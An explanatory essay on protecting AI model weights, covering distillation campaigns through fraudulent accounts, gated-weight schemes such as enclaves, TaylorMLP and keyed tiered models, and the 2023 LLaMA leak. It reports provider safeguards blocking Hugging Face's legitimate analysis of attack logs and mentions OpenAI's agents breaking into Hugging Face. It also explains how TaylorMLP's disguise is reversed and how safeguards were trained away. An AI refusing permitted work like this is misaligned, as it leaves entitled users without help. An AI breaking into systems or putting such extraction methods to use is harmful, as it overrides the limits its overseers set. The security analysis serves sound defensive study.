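In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign, counting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22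 April and 5 June (Freifeld, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Freifeld's request for comment.

The totals are large, but the average account's use was modest. The February figures average about 690 exchanges per account. The Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 over 45 days, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily match. A per-account limit low enough to catch most of these accounts would therefore also have annoyed paying customers.

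Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one ability. It noticed MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

A distiller still has to train a model. If the average answer in the February campaigns was 1,000 tokens long, the three companies together collected about 16.5 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the text Meta used to train the largest LLaMA. That could teach a capable model new habits and skills, but it would be far too little to train one from scratch. Someone who downloads leaked weights needs no training run and gets the original model, including abilities that a distiller's prompts would have missed.

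It is harder to say how much these companies gained. Anthropic argues that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models, and that this strengthens the case for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. A count of exchanges can't establish how much their progress depends on those abilities. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the February total, although it sought valuable material such as step-by-step reasoning.

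Closing an account stops only future queries, and many more accounts are available. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, describes a grey market that resells access to American models to customers in China for as much as 70 to 90% below the official price. Most of these customers are not distilling models; they include students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. Some resellers also sell records of their customers' conversations to companies that train models, so a distiller may not need accounts of its own. Uren expects these sellers to adapt to anything short of an outright ban.

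Anthropic is trying to make its models' answers less useful for training other models but no worse for customers. This sounds difficult, because people and models learn from a good explanation in much the same way. Anthropic has also tightened checks on the kinds of account that fraudsters exploited most often, including education and security research accounts. Honest researchers will have to go through those checks too.

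A user can even work out a few of a model's weights from its answers. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models through the company's API for under $20. One layer is not enough to run a model, and providers have since restricted the outputs that made the attack easy.

### Weights that need permission to run

Several groups have looked for ways to share a model file that is useless, slow or limited until the developer grants fuller access. This would suit a hospital that can't send its records away, and it would make a leak less serious. The main proposals are hardware enclaves, TaylorMLP, which disguises the weights, and tiered models, which require a secret key to unlock extra abilities.

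| Scheme | What the recipient holds | What the developer withholds | Cost | If the secret gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware enclave | Encrypted weights and a special chip | The decryption key | Suitable hardware and some speed | Anyone with the encrypted file can make an ordinary copy |
| TaylorMLP | A disguised model that runs slowly | Some of the original weights | Four to ten times slower on an 8-billion-weight model | There is no key, but the disguise can be undone |
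| Tiered model | All the weights | A key that rearranges some of them | About 5% more training, from scratch | Everyone who has the file can unlock it |

**Enclaves.** An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents the rest of the machine can't read. The developer sends the recipient encrypted weights. The recipient's chip then produces a signed statement identifying itself and the software it is running. If the developer is satisfied with the statement, it sends the key straight to the enclave. The chip decrypts the weights inside the enclave and returns only the model's answers. The developer can withdraw access by refusing to send the key the next time the machine starts.

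An enclave lets the recipient do only what its software allows. It therefore keeps the hospital's records private but gives a researcher no more freedom than a remote server would. Its security also depends on the chip's owner being unable to extract its secrets. In October 2025 academics demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which a recipient always has. A separate decryption key for each recipient would help identify whose copy was compromised, but one decrypted copy is enough for a leak.

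The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted considered enclaves important but did not rank them among the five most cost-effective tasks. Cryptographic methods can remove the need for trusted hardware by computing on data that stays encrypted, but Yang and colleagues describe this as orders of magnitude slower than running the model normally.

**TaylorMLP.** Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Taylor Unswift*, proposed a disguise that needs no special chip. In each layer of a language model, one block computes

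y = W · f(z + b) + c

where z comes from the block's input, f is a fixed curve that everyone knows, and W, b and c are learned weights. Near any chosen point z₀, a Taylor series can approximate the curve with a sum of powers of (z − z₀). TaylorMLP multiplies the coefficients of that series into W and publishes only the products:

Θₙ = W × f⁽ⁿ⁾(z₀ + b) / n!

Here f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the curve's *n*th derivative. The user adds up the terms Θₙ × (z − z₀)ⁿ and gets nearly the same answer as the original block, without having W or b. More terms make the answer more accurate and the model slower. Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B, disguising about 1.3 billion of its weights. With the series cut off after the first term, the model's average score on four tests fell from 44.0% to 20.7%. With terms up to the fourth power, the score was back at 44.0%, and each token took 4.3 times as long. Terms up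 to the eighth power made the model more than ten times slower.

The designers wanted the model to be slow so that a company could try it on private data but would have to ask the developer for the original weights before using it on a large scale. The company would then have an ordinary copy that anyone on its staff could leak.

The formula shows why Yang and colleagues could undo the disguise in 2025. Dividing Θ₂ by Θ₁ cancels W and leaves f″(z₀ + b) / (2f′(z₀ + b)). The curve and z₀ are public, so b is the only unknown. If more than one value of b fits, the later terms can determine which is correct. Dividing Θ₁ by f′(z₀ + b) then gives W.

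Preventing recovery of the original weights is also the weakest of the security goals that Yang and colleagues define. A disguise could hide them perfectly and still fail if somebody found a faster way to run the disguised weights. A user could also distil a slow local copy into a fast model, with no provider monitoring the traffic.

**Tiered models.** *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing all the weights and withholding only a key for rearranging about 5% of them. The key lists pairs of components in different layers to swap. The published file works as an ordinary language model, and making the swaps turns it into one with extra abilities.

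Rearranging a finished model would break it, so the developer has to train both versions together from the start. Most training steps use only the public arrangement. In the good setting that needs the least compute, every twentieth step also uses the keyed arrangement, which adds the 5% to training compute. The movable weights learn only from the keyed steps, so the public version comes to depend on the other weights. The developer then trains the movable weights on the restricted material, with a penalty for any change in how the public version behaves.

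El Feghali and colleagues tried this with harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. One model memorised facts about 400 invented people and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. Another learned to follow instructions, and an AI judge preferred its answers more than 85% of the time with the key and about 15% without. In a third test, the researchers taught Spanish to the keyed version, and the public version's Spanish did not improve.

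These were small models. The larger had 650 million weights, about a tenth as many as the smallest LLaMA, and it is unclear whether abilities separate as neatly in a model thousands of times larger. Earlier schemes that put a password in the prompt failed because a little fine-tuning brought out the locked behaviour. El Feghali and colleagues report that their scheme resists such fine-tuning, and that part of a key is not enough to unlock the model. But someone with their own Spanish texts could presumably teach the public version Spanish, and the same goes for more dangerous subjects if the material is available.

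A leak of the whole key would be worse than a leak of gated weights in one respect, because everyone would already have the file. A list of 10,000 swaps, at four bytes for each position, would take up only 80 KB, small enough to email. Anyone who had the key could use it, as with the link that Meta sent to LLaMA's applicants, except that Meta could close its link. The developer of a tiered model could only train a new one with a different key and hope that people switched to it. Everyone at the same level would use the same key, so a leaked key would not identify the leaker, whereas a fingerprint in each recipient's copy might.

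The key therefore needs the same protection that the weights needed. It might be easier to protect, because a developer could keep it in an enclave or on a few of its own servers. If the developer emailed the key to 1,000 approved researchers, this much smaller file could leak just as the weights could in a gated release.

### Who decides which research happens

Critics of structured access usually object that it lets a company decide who may study its product. A developer with a gated release also chooses whom to approve, but one that hosts the model can, after approving someone, read every prompt, forbid certain experiments and close the person's account if their findings are embarrassing. Even if it never does, a researcher who depends on access has a reason to avoid awkward questions.

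A provider can obstruct useful work without meaning to. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with leading models behind commercial APIs. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* reports that the providers' safeguards blocked the logs because they were full of malicious commands. The safeguards could not distinguish Hugging Face's staff, who had every right to read the logs, from an attacker. The team instead used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download.

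OpenMined, a non-profit that develops technology for sharing data under controlled conditions, suggests that the team could have earned a narrow exception by proving who it was and where the logs came from. That might work for a company with an established security team. An independent researcher would find it harder, and in either case the provider would still decide what counted as proof.

Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere might use them. Anthropic responded by disabling both models worldwide, and announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls. For those 18 days, any outside study that depended on the models had to stop, wherever the researcher lived, while a university with a downloaded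 model could have continued its work. The US Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that customers may avoid building American models into important work if they can lose them suddenly, and that Chinese developers stand to benefit.

The objection is strongest for research that checks a developer's own claims, because the developer has the most to lose from the result. It is weaker as an argument for handing out weights. Instead of releasing the file, a developer could publish its reasons for closing accounts, promise to keep each version available for a fixed number of years, and let an outside panel approve applications. Researchers would still have to trust the developer to keep its promises when a study's findings were unfavorable to it.

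A more independent arrangement would put the model on servers run by a public body, such as a national laboratory or one of the government institutes that test AI. That body could approve studies the developer disliked and keep the prompts confidential. It would need a copy of the weights, which it could leak. But one extra copy, in a place with full-time security staff, adds far less risk than a hundred copies on university machines, and it could serve the same researchers.

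## What the leaks led to

Within four weeks of the LLaMA leak, developers had made the model run on laptops and turned it into chatbots that seemed close to OpenAI's, for a few hundred dollars each. Other people used leaked models for fake pornography and violent role-play. Nobody is publicly known to have traced a flood of AI-written spam or propaganda to LLaMA, though many observers expected one.

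### llama.cpp, Alpaca and Vicuna

On 10 March 2023, about a week after the torrent appeared, Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Sofia, published a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary computer. In his first notes for *llama.cpp* (2023), he wrote that he wanted to run the model on a MacBook with each weight stored in four bits, that he had written the program in an evening, and that he had "no idea if it works correctly".

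Willison had the smallest LLaMA model running on a laptop that night and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning. Quantization had cut the two files to 4 GB and just under 8 GB. Over the next two days, other users got the smallest model running on a Raspberry Pi, at about 10 seconds per token, and on a Pixel 6 phone, at 26 seconds. At those speeds, a 100-token answer would have taken about 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and 43 minutes on the phone, which was too slow to be practical, but the laptop version was usable.

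LLaMA was still awkward to talk to because it continued a text instead of following instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford announced a fix, *Alpaca*, on 13 March. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more from these examples for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on the results, which took three hours on eight data-centre GPUs and cost less than $100.

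Those 24 GPU-hours are about 0.03% of the 82,000 that Meta used to train the model. A team with the weights could therefore skip nearly all the computation needed to make a chatbot. In a blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and those of text-davinci-003 won 89 times. Five of Alpaca's student authors judged the answers, and the test covered only single instructions, so it doesn't establish that the two models were equally good.

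A team from Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) puts the training cost at around $300. The team kept it low by renting spare computing capacity that the provider could withdraw at any time. When GPT-4 marked the answers to 80 questions, Vicuna's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code.

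Both chatbots were early examples of applying distillation to someone else's weights, as they were trained on the output of OpenAI's models. Willison (2023) pointed out in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that OpenAI's terms banned using its services to develop competing models. The Stanford team listed that ban, LLaMA's licence and the lack of adequate safety measures among its reasons for forbidding commercial use of Alpaca.

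### Which projects needed the leak

Alpaca and Vicuna would probably have appeared without the leak. Meta's access form was meant for academic researchers, and the Stanford team openly asked the company for guidance before releasing any weights.

Both teams later published their work without publishing LLaMA by subtracting Meta's original weights from their own and releasing only the differences. Anyone with LLaMA could add the differences to its weights to get the finished chatbot, and the differences were useless without it. In principle this preserved Meta's access restrictions, but anyone could download LLaMA's weights from the torrent.

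llama.cpp is a mixed case. The program contains no weights, and Meta had already published its own code for running the model, so an approved researcher could have written something similar. But a program for running LLaMA at home would have had few users if only approved researchers had the files. It became important well beyond LLaMA. Willison later wrote that it was hard to overstate Gerganov's impact on running models locally, when his company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face.

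The LLaMA leak mattered most to hobbyists and small companies that Meta would not have approved. Jerry Meng, who created an uncensored chatbot called Kindroid, said the leak was "pivotal in getting it in the hands of tinkerers" (Weiss and Sternlicht, 2024, *Meta and OpenAI have spawned a wave of AI sex companions*). Another chatbot maker told Weiss and Sternlicht that LLaMA was a huge improvement over earlier open models.

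Even so, the leak gave many of these people only a few months' head start. The founders of eight such services told Weiss and Sternlicht that they used or had used Meta's models, but some built on Llama 2, which Meta made widely available in July 2023. Chub AI, which had the most graphic content the reporters saw, launched its own chat service that month using Llama 2 rather than the leaked model. Its users' most popular scenarios were sexual role-play involving children.

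### Misuse with evidence behind it

The clearest misuse of a leaked model came before LLaMA. According to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*, 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities without their consent in August 2022, using Stable Diffusion after it reportedly leaked there. The evidence that they used the leaked copy is thin, since the entry rests on a single news report.

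Stability AI released the same weights publicly within days, so the leak brought this harm forward only slightly. Much greater harm followed the open release. Kapoor and colleagues describe how users got around the model's filters and how pornography made with models derived from it, some of it resembling real people, spread across the internet. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 modified open image models had become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

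Most of the documented LLaMA cases involve chatbots. The AI Incident Database's *Alleged Exploitation of Meta's Open-Source LLaMA Model for NSFW and Violent Content* describes Allie, a chatbot that took part in role-play involving rape and abuse. Its anonymous maker defended it as a safe outlet because the only other participant was a computer. He was a hobbyist who wanted fewer restrictions than commercial chatbots allowed, so he almost certainly depended on the leak. YouTube tutorials recommended another model for building uncensored chatbots, and a Meta spokeswoman said that it had also become public outside the company's approval process.

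In other cases the connection is weaker. *Runaway LLaMA* describes BasedGPT, a bot on the chat platform Discord that produced hate speech, but its maker said he had downloaded LLaMA legitimately. If so, an approved recipient misused the model, and preventing the leak would not have stopped him. People also used the leaked model to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations with their matches, which is deceptive but much less serious than organised fraud.

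The leaks probably didn't lead to ChatBIT, the Chinese military chatbot, because its makers most likely started from Llama 2, which Meta released publicly. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*, also describe a paper in which two researchers at a state-owned Chinese aircraft maker used Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic warfare. Meta called any use of its models by the Chinese army unauthorised.

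### Harms that people predicted but did not find

The Verge reported that after the leak, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish wrote, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Willison was delighted to have the model on a laptop, but he also expected romance scams, disinformation and automated radicalisation.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, were more sceptical. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published within days of the leak, they noted that slightly weaker models such as GPT-J had been available for years with no documented malicious use outside a research study. They thought the cost of writing lies or spam was not what held people back. A spammer's main problem is finding the few recipients who will fall for a scam, and cheaper text doesn't make them easier to find.

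They also proposed that people rethink the risk if there were still no reports of malicious use after a few months. The evidence on spam and propaganda mostly supports them. The chatbots that reporters found in the following year were disturbing but did not amount to the predicted wave of fraud. According to Lawfare, several analyses of the 2024 elections concluded that fears of an AI-driven wave of misinformation were largely overblown, although foreign actors did use generative AI to try to influence the American vote.

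The absence of reports is only moderate evidence. Nobody keeps logs of what people do with a copy on their own machine, and a phishing email doesn't reveal which model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answered this objection by pointing out that people had quickly noticed other misuse, such as AI-written student essays and magazine submissions. But students and magazine contributors submit their work to someone likely to check it, whereas a competent fraudster tries not to be noticed. A moderate increase in AI-written spam could have gone unrecorded, though an enormous one probably couldn't.

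By 2026, misuse of open language models was better documented. Casper and colleagues cite research that found versions tuned for malicious tasks, and they count thousands of models whose users had trained away the safeguards. Most of these users did not need a leak, because they could start from a model its developer had published.

### Marginal risk

Whether a leak does much harm depends on what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the harm a model adds beyond what existing tools allow. A language model that repeats a dangerous fact from Wikipedia adds little marginal risk, even if its answer looks alarming.

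Kapoor and colleagues divide the assessment of a model's misuse risk into six steps. The analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence that the model adds to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the main assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

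"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models," a paper from early 2024, assessed the marginal risk of open models in two cases. It found the risk low for finding flaws in software, since attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. It found the risk considerable for sexual images of real people. Photoshop and face-swapping programs already existed, and one Telegram bot had made more than 100,000 such images, but an open model could be tuned to a particular person and then used by someone with no skill, on a laptop or phone.

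The same steps give very different results for the 2023 LLaMA leak and a hypothetical 2026 leak of a model far ahead of anything people can download.

| Step | Spam written with LLaMA, 2023 | Attacks using a far more capable model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Fraudsters send more messages, or more personal ones | Criminals or governments find unknown flaws in software |
| Risk without the leak | Spam was already cheap and common | Attackers use weaker tools and open models |
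| Existing defences | Filters, which also catch spam that people write | Updates, which take time to write and install |
| Added risk | Probably low | Possibly high until open models catch up |
| Ease of defence | Fairly easy, by improving the filters | Hard to do quickly |
| Main uncertainty | How much misuse went unreported | How far ahead the model is, and how fast defenders work |

LLaMA's lead was also short. In May 2023, less than three months after the leak, a team in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 40B, which Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, considered better. People without access to LLaMA could then download a model at least as good.

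A rough formula for the harm a leak adds is

H = (r₁ − r₀) × L

where *r*₀ is the monthly harm without the leak, *r*₁ is the monthly harm with it, and *L* is the number of months before an equally capable open model appears. Suppose criminals carry out 10 serious attacks a month and a leaked model four months ahead of its open rivals raises this to 12. The leak adds eight attacks. If it raises the number to 100, the leak adds 360. These numbers are invented, but they show why a lead of only a few months can still be dangerous if the model is much better at something harmful.

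Mozilla estimates the lag, *L*, at about four months, while Casper and colleagues cite work that puts it at 6 to 12 months. The formula also assumes that open developers will eventually release models with the same dangerous ability. If they filter the relevant material out of their training data, as some are trying to do, a leaked copy could remain the best tool for much longer.

Kapoor and colleagues' low risk rating for finding software flaws no longer holds in 2026. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic tried to preserve that advantage by restricting the release of Mythos and letting about 40 companies look for flaws in their software first. If the weights had leaked on the first day, attackers could have searched the same software at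 the same time, without a provider monitoring them.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee overseeing technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the "leak" (their quotation marks) of LLaMA. They argued that Meta had put so little protection around the model that the company "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" (US Senate letter, 2023).

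The senators acknowledged that open models help researchers find weaknesses and keep a few companies from dominating the field. But they complained that Meta seemed not to have seriously assessed what would happen if the weights leaked. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered using an API or a restricted environment on its own servers instead of distributing the weights. Meta does not appear to have published its answers.

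The letter's evidence of harm was weaker. The senators complained that LLaMA would write a message impersonating someone's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Nearly any model without safety training would have done the same, including several that people could already download. The senators also cited Alpaca, whose public demo Stanford had closed. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT with less than $600* (2023) dates the closure to 21 March and quotes the team citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. But the demo ran on servers that Stanford controlled, so the team could shut it down.

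Critics thought the letter threatened open research. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, told VentureBeat that it amounted to intimidation because it implied an "or else" without proposing any law. Vipul Ved Prakash, whose company was building an open replacement for LLaMA, dismissed the worry about spam. He had helped create a widely used spam filter and said spammers had much cheaper ways to write their messages. Prakash had a commercial interest in open models, but his point fits what Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in March.

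Manning accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation but did not consider its release an unacceptable risk. The leading companies had much larger models, and Falcon's release suggested to him that LLaMA had done little to speed the technology's spread. He preferred to regulate how people use a model. His argument works for LLaMA because substitutes existed, but it would be much weaker for a model without them.

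### Whether the leak led to Llama 2

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but told his staff that Meta remained committed to open science. Six weeks later the company released Llama 2, which almost anyone who accepted the terms could download and use commercially. Only companies whose services had more than 700 million users needed a separate licence.

The leak may have contributed to Meta's decision to open up, but the order of events alone doesn't show that it caused the decision. The leak showed demand for a downloadable model, and developers such as Gerganov improved the software around LLaMA at no cost to Meta. By then, Meta also knew that limiting access to researchers had achieved little.

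There is no public evidence that the leak caused Meta's decision to release Llama 2 more widely, and Meta had other reasons. It started training Llama 2 in January 2023, before the leak. Fortune reported that days after the leak, Meta said it would continue its open research practices. The senators' letter mentions that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. More than 100,000 people had asked for access to the first LLaMA, which would have been a good reason for a wider release even without the leak.

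### Is a leaky gate worth having?

Chris Meserole, a technology policy researcher who later headed the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considered restricted releases that leak the worst arrangement, because they keep out only the people who follow the rules. After LLaMA leaked, a fraudster could download it in an afternoon, while a researcher who wanted to study its dangers but had no approved application had to wait or break the terms.

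The strength of this argument depends on who the developer wants to keep out. Nearly every established company follows the rules, so LLaMA's ban on commercial use continued to affect them after the leak. The ban seems to have affected even Chub AI, whose founder was not cautious about content. He cited Llama 2's commercial licence when explaining how Meta had helped businesses like his. Access restrictions can therefore still do much to protect a developer's commercial interests after a leak, but they can do little to stop criminals.

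Supporters of gates also argue that they give developers time to learn how a model is used. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that a developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before the weights are public. OpenAI did something similar with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing larger versions over nine months while it looked for misuse, and it found none. Each stage lasted long enough to learn from because OpenAI kept the bigger models to itself. Stable Diffusion's weights reportedly leaked about a week into its research stage, which left little time to learn anything.

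Gated access can also make recipients accountable, since the developer knows who received the files. This works only if the developer keeps good records and acts on them, and Meta took no public action against the LLaMA leaker.

Supporters of open release think publishing a model is better than pretending to control it. Matthew Di Ferrante, the engineer who checked the leaked files, told The Verge that open systems were a net good because they prevent OpenAI and a few others from becoming the only companies able to offer complex models. Open release also gives independent researchers the same access as everyone else, and it makes the developer plan for misuse from the start instead of relying on an access form. This is a strong case for releasing a model like LLaMA, whose marginal risk was probably low. It doesn't help when a developer is unwilling to publish a model, and the alternative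 to a gated release that may leak is then to keep the weights on a server.

Stella Biderman, whose laboratory EleutherAI publishes open models, worried that leaks would damage trust. She told The Verge that others will find it harder to release anything if people don't respect a developer's good-faith attempt to share a model with researchers. Meta became more open after the LLaMA leak, but another company could easily have responded by refusing to share its weights with academics.
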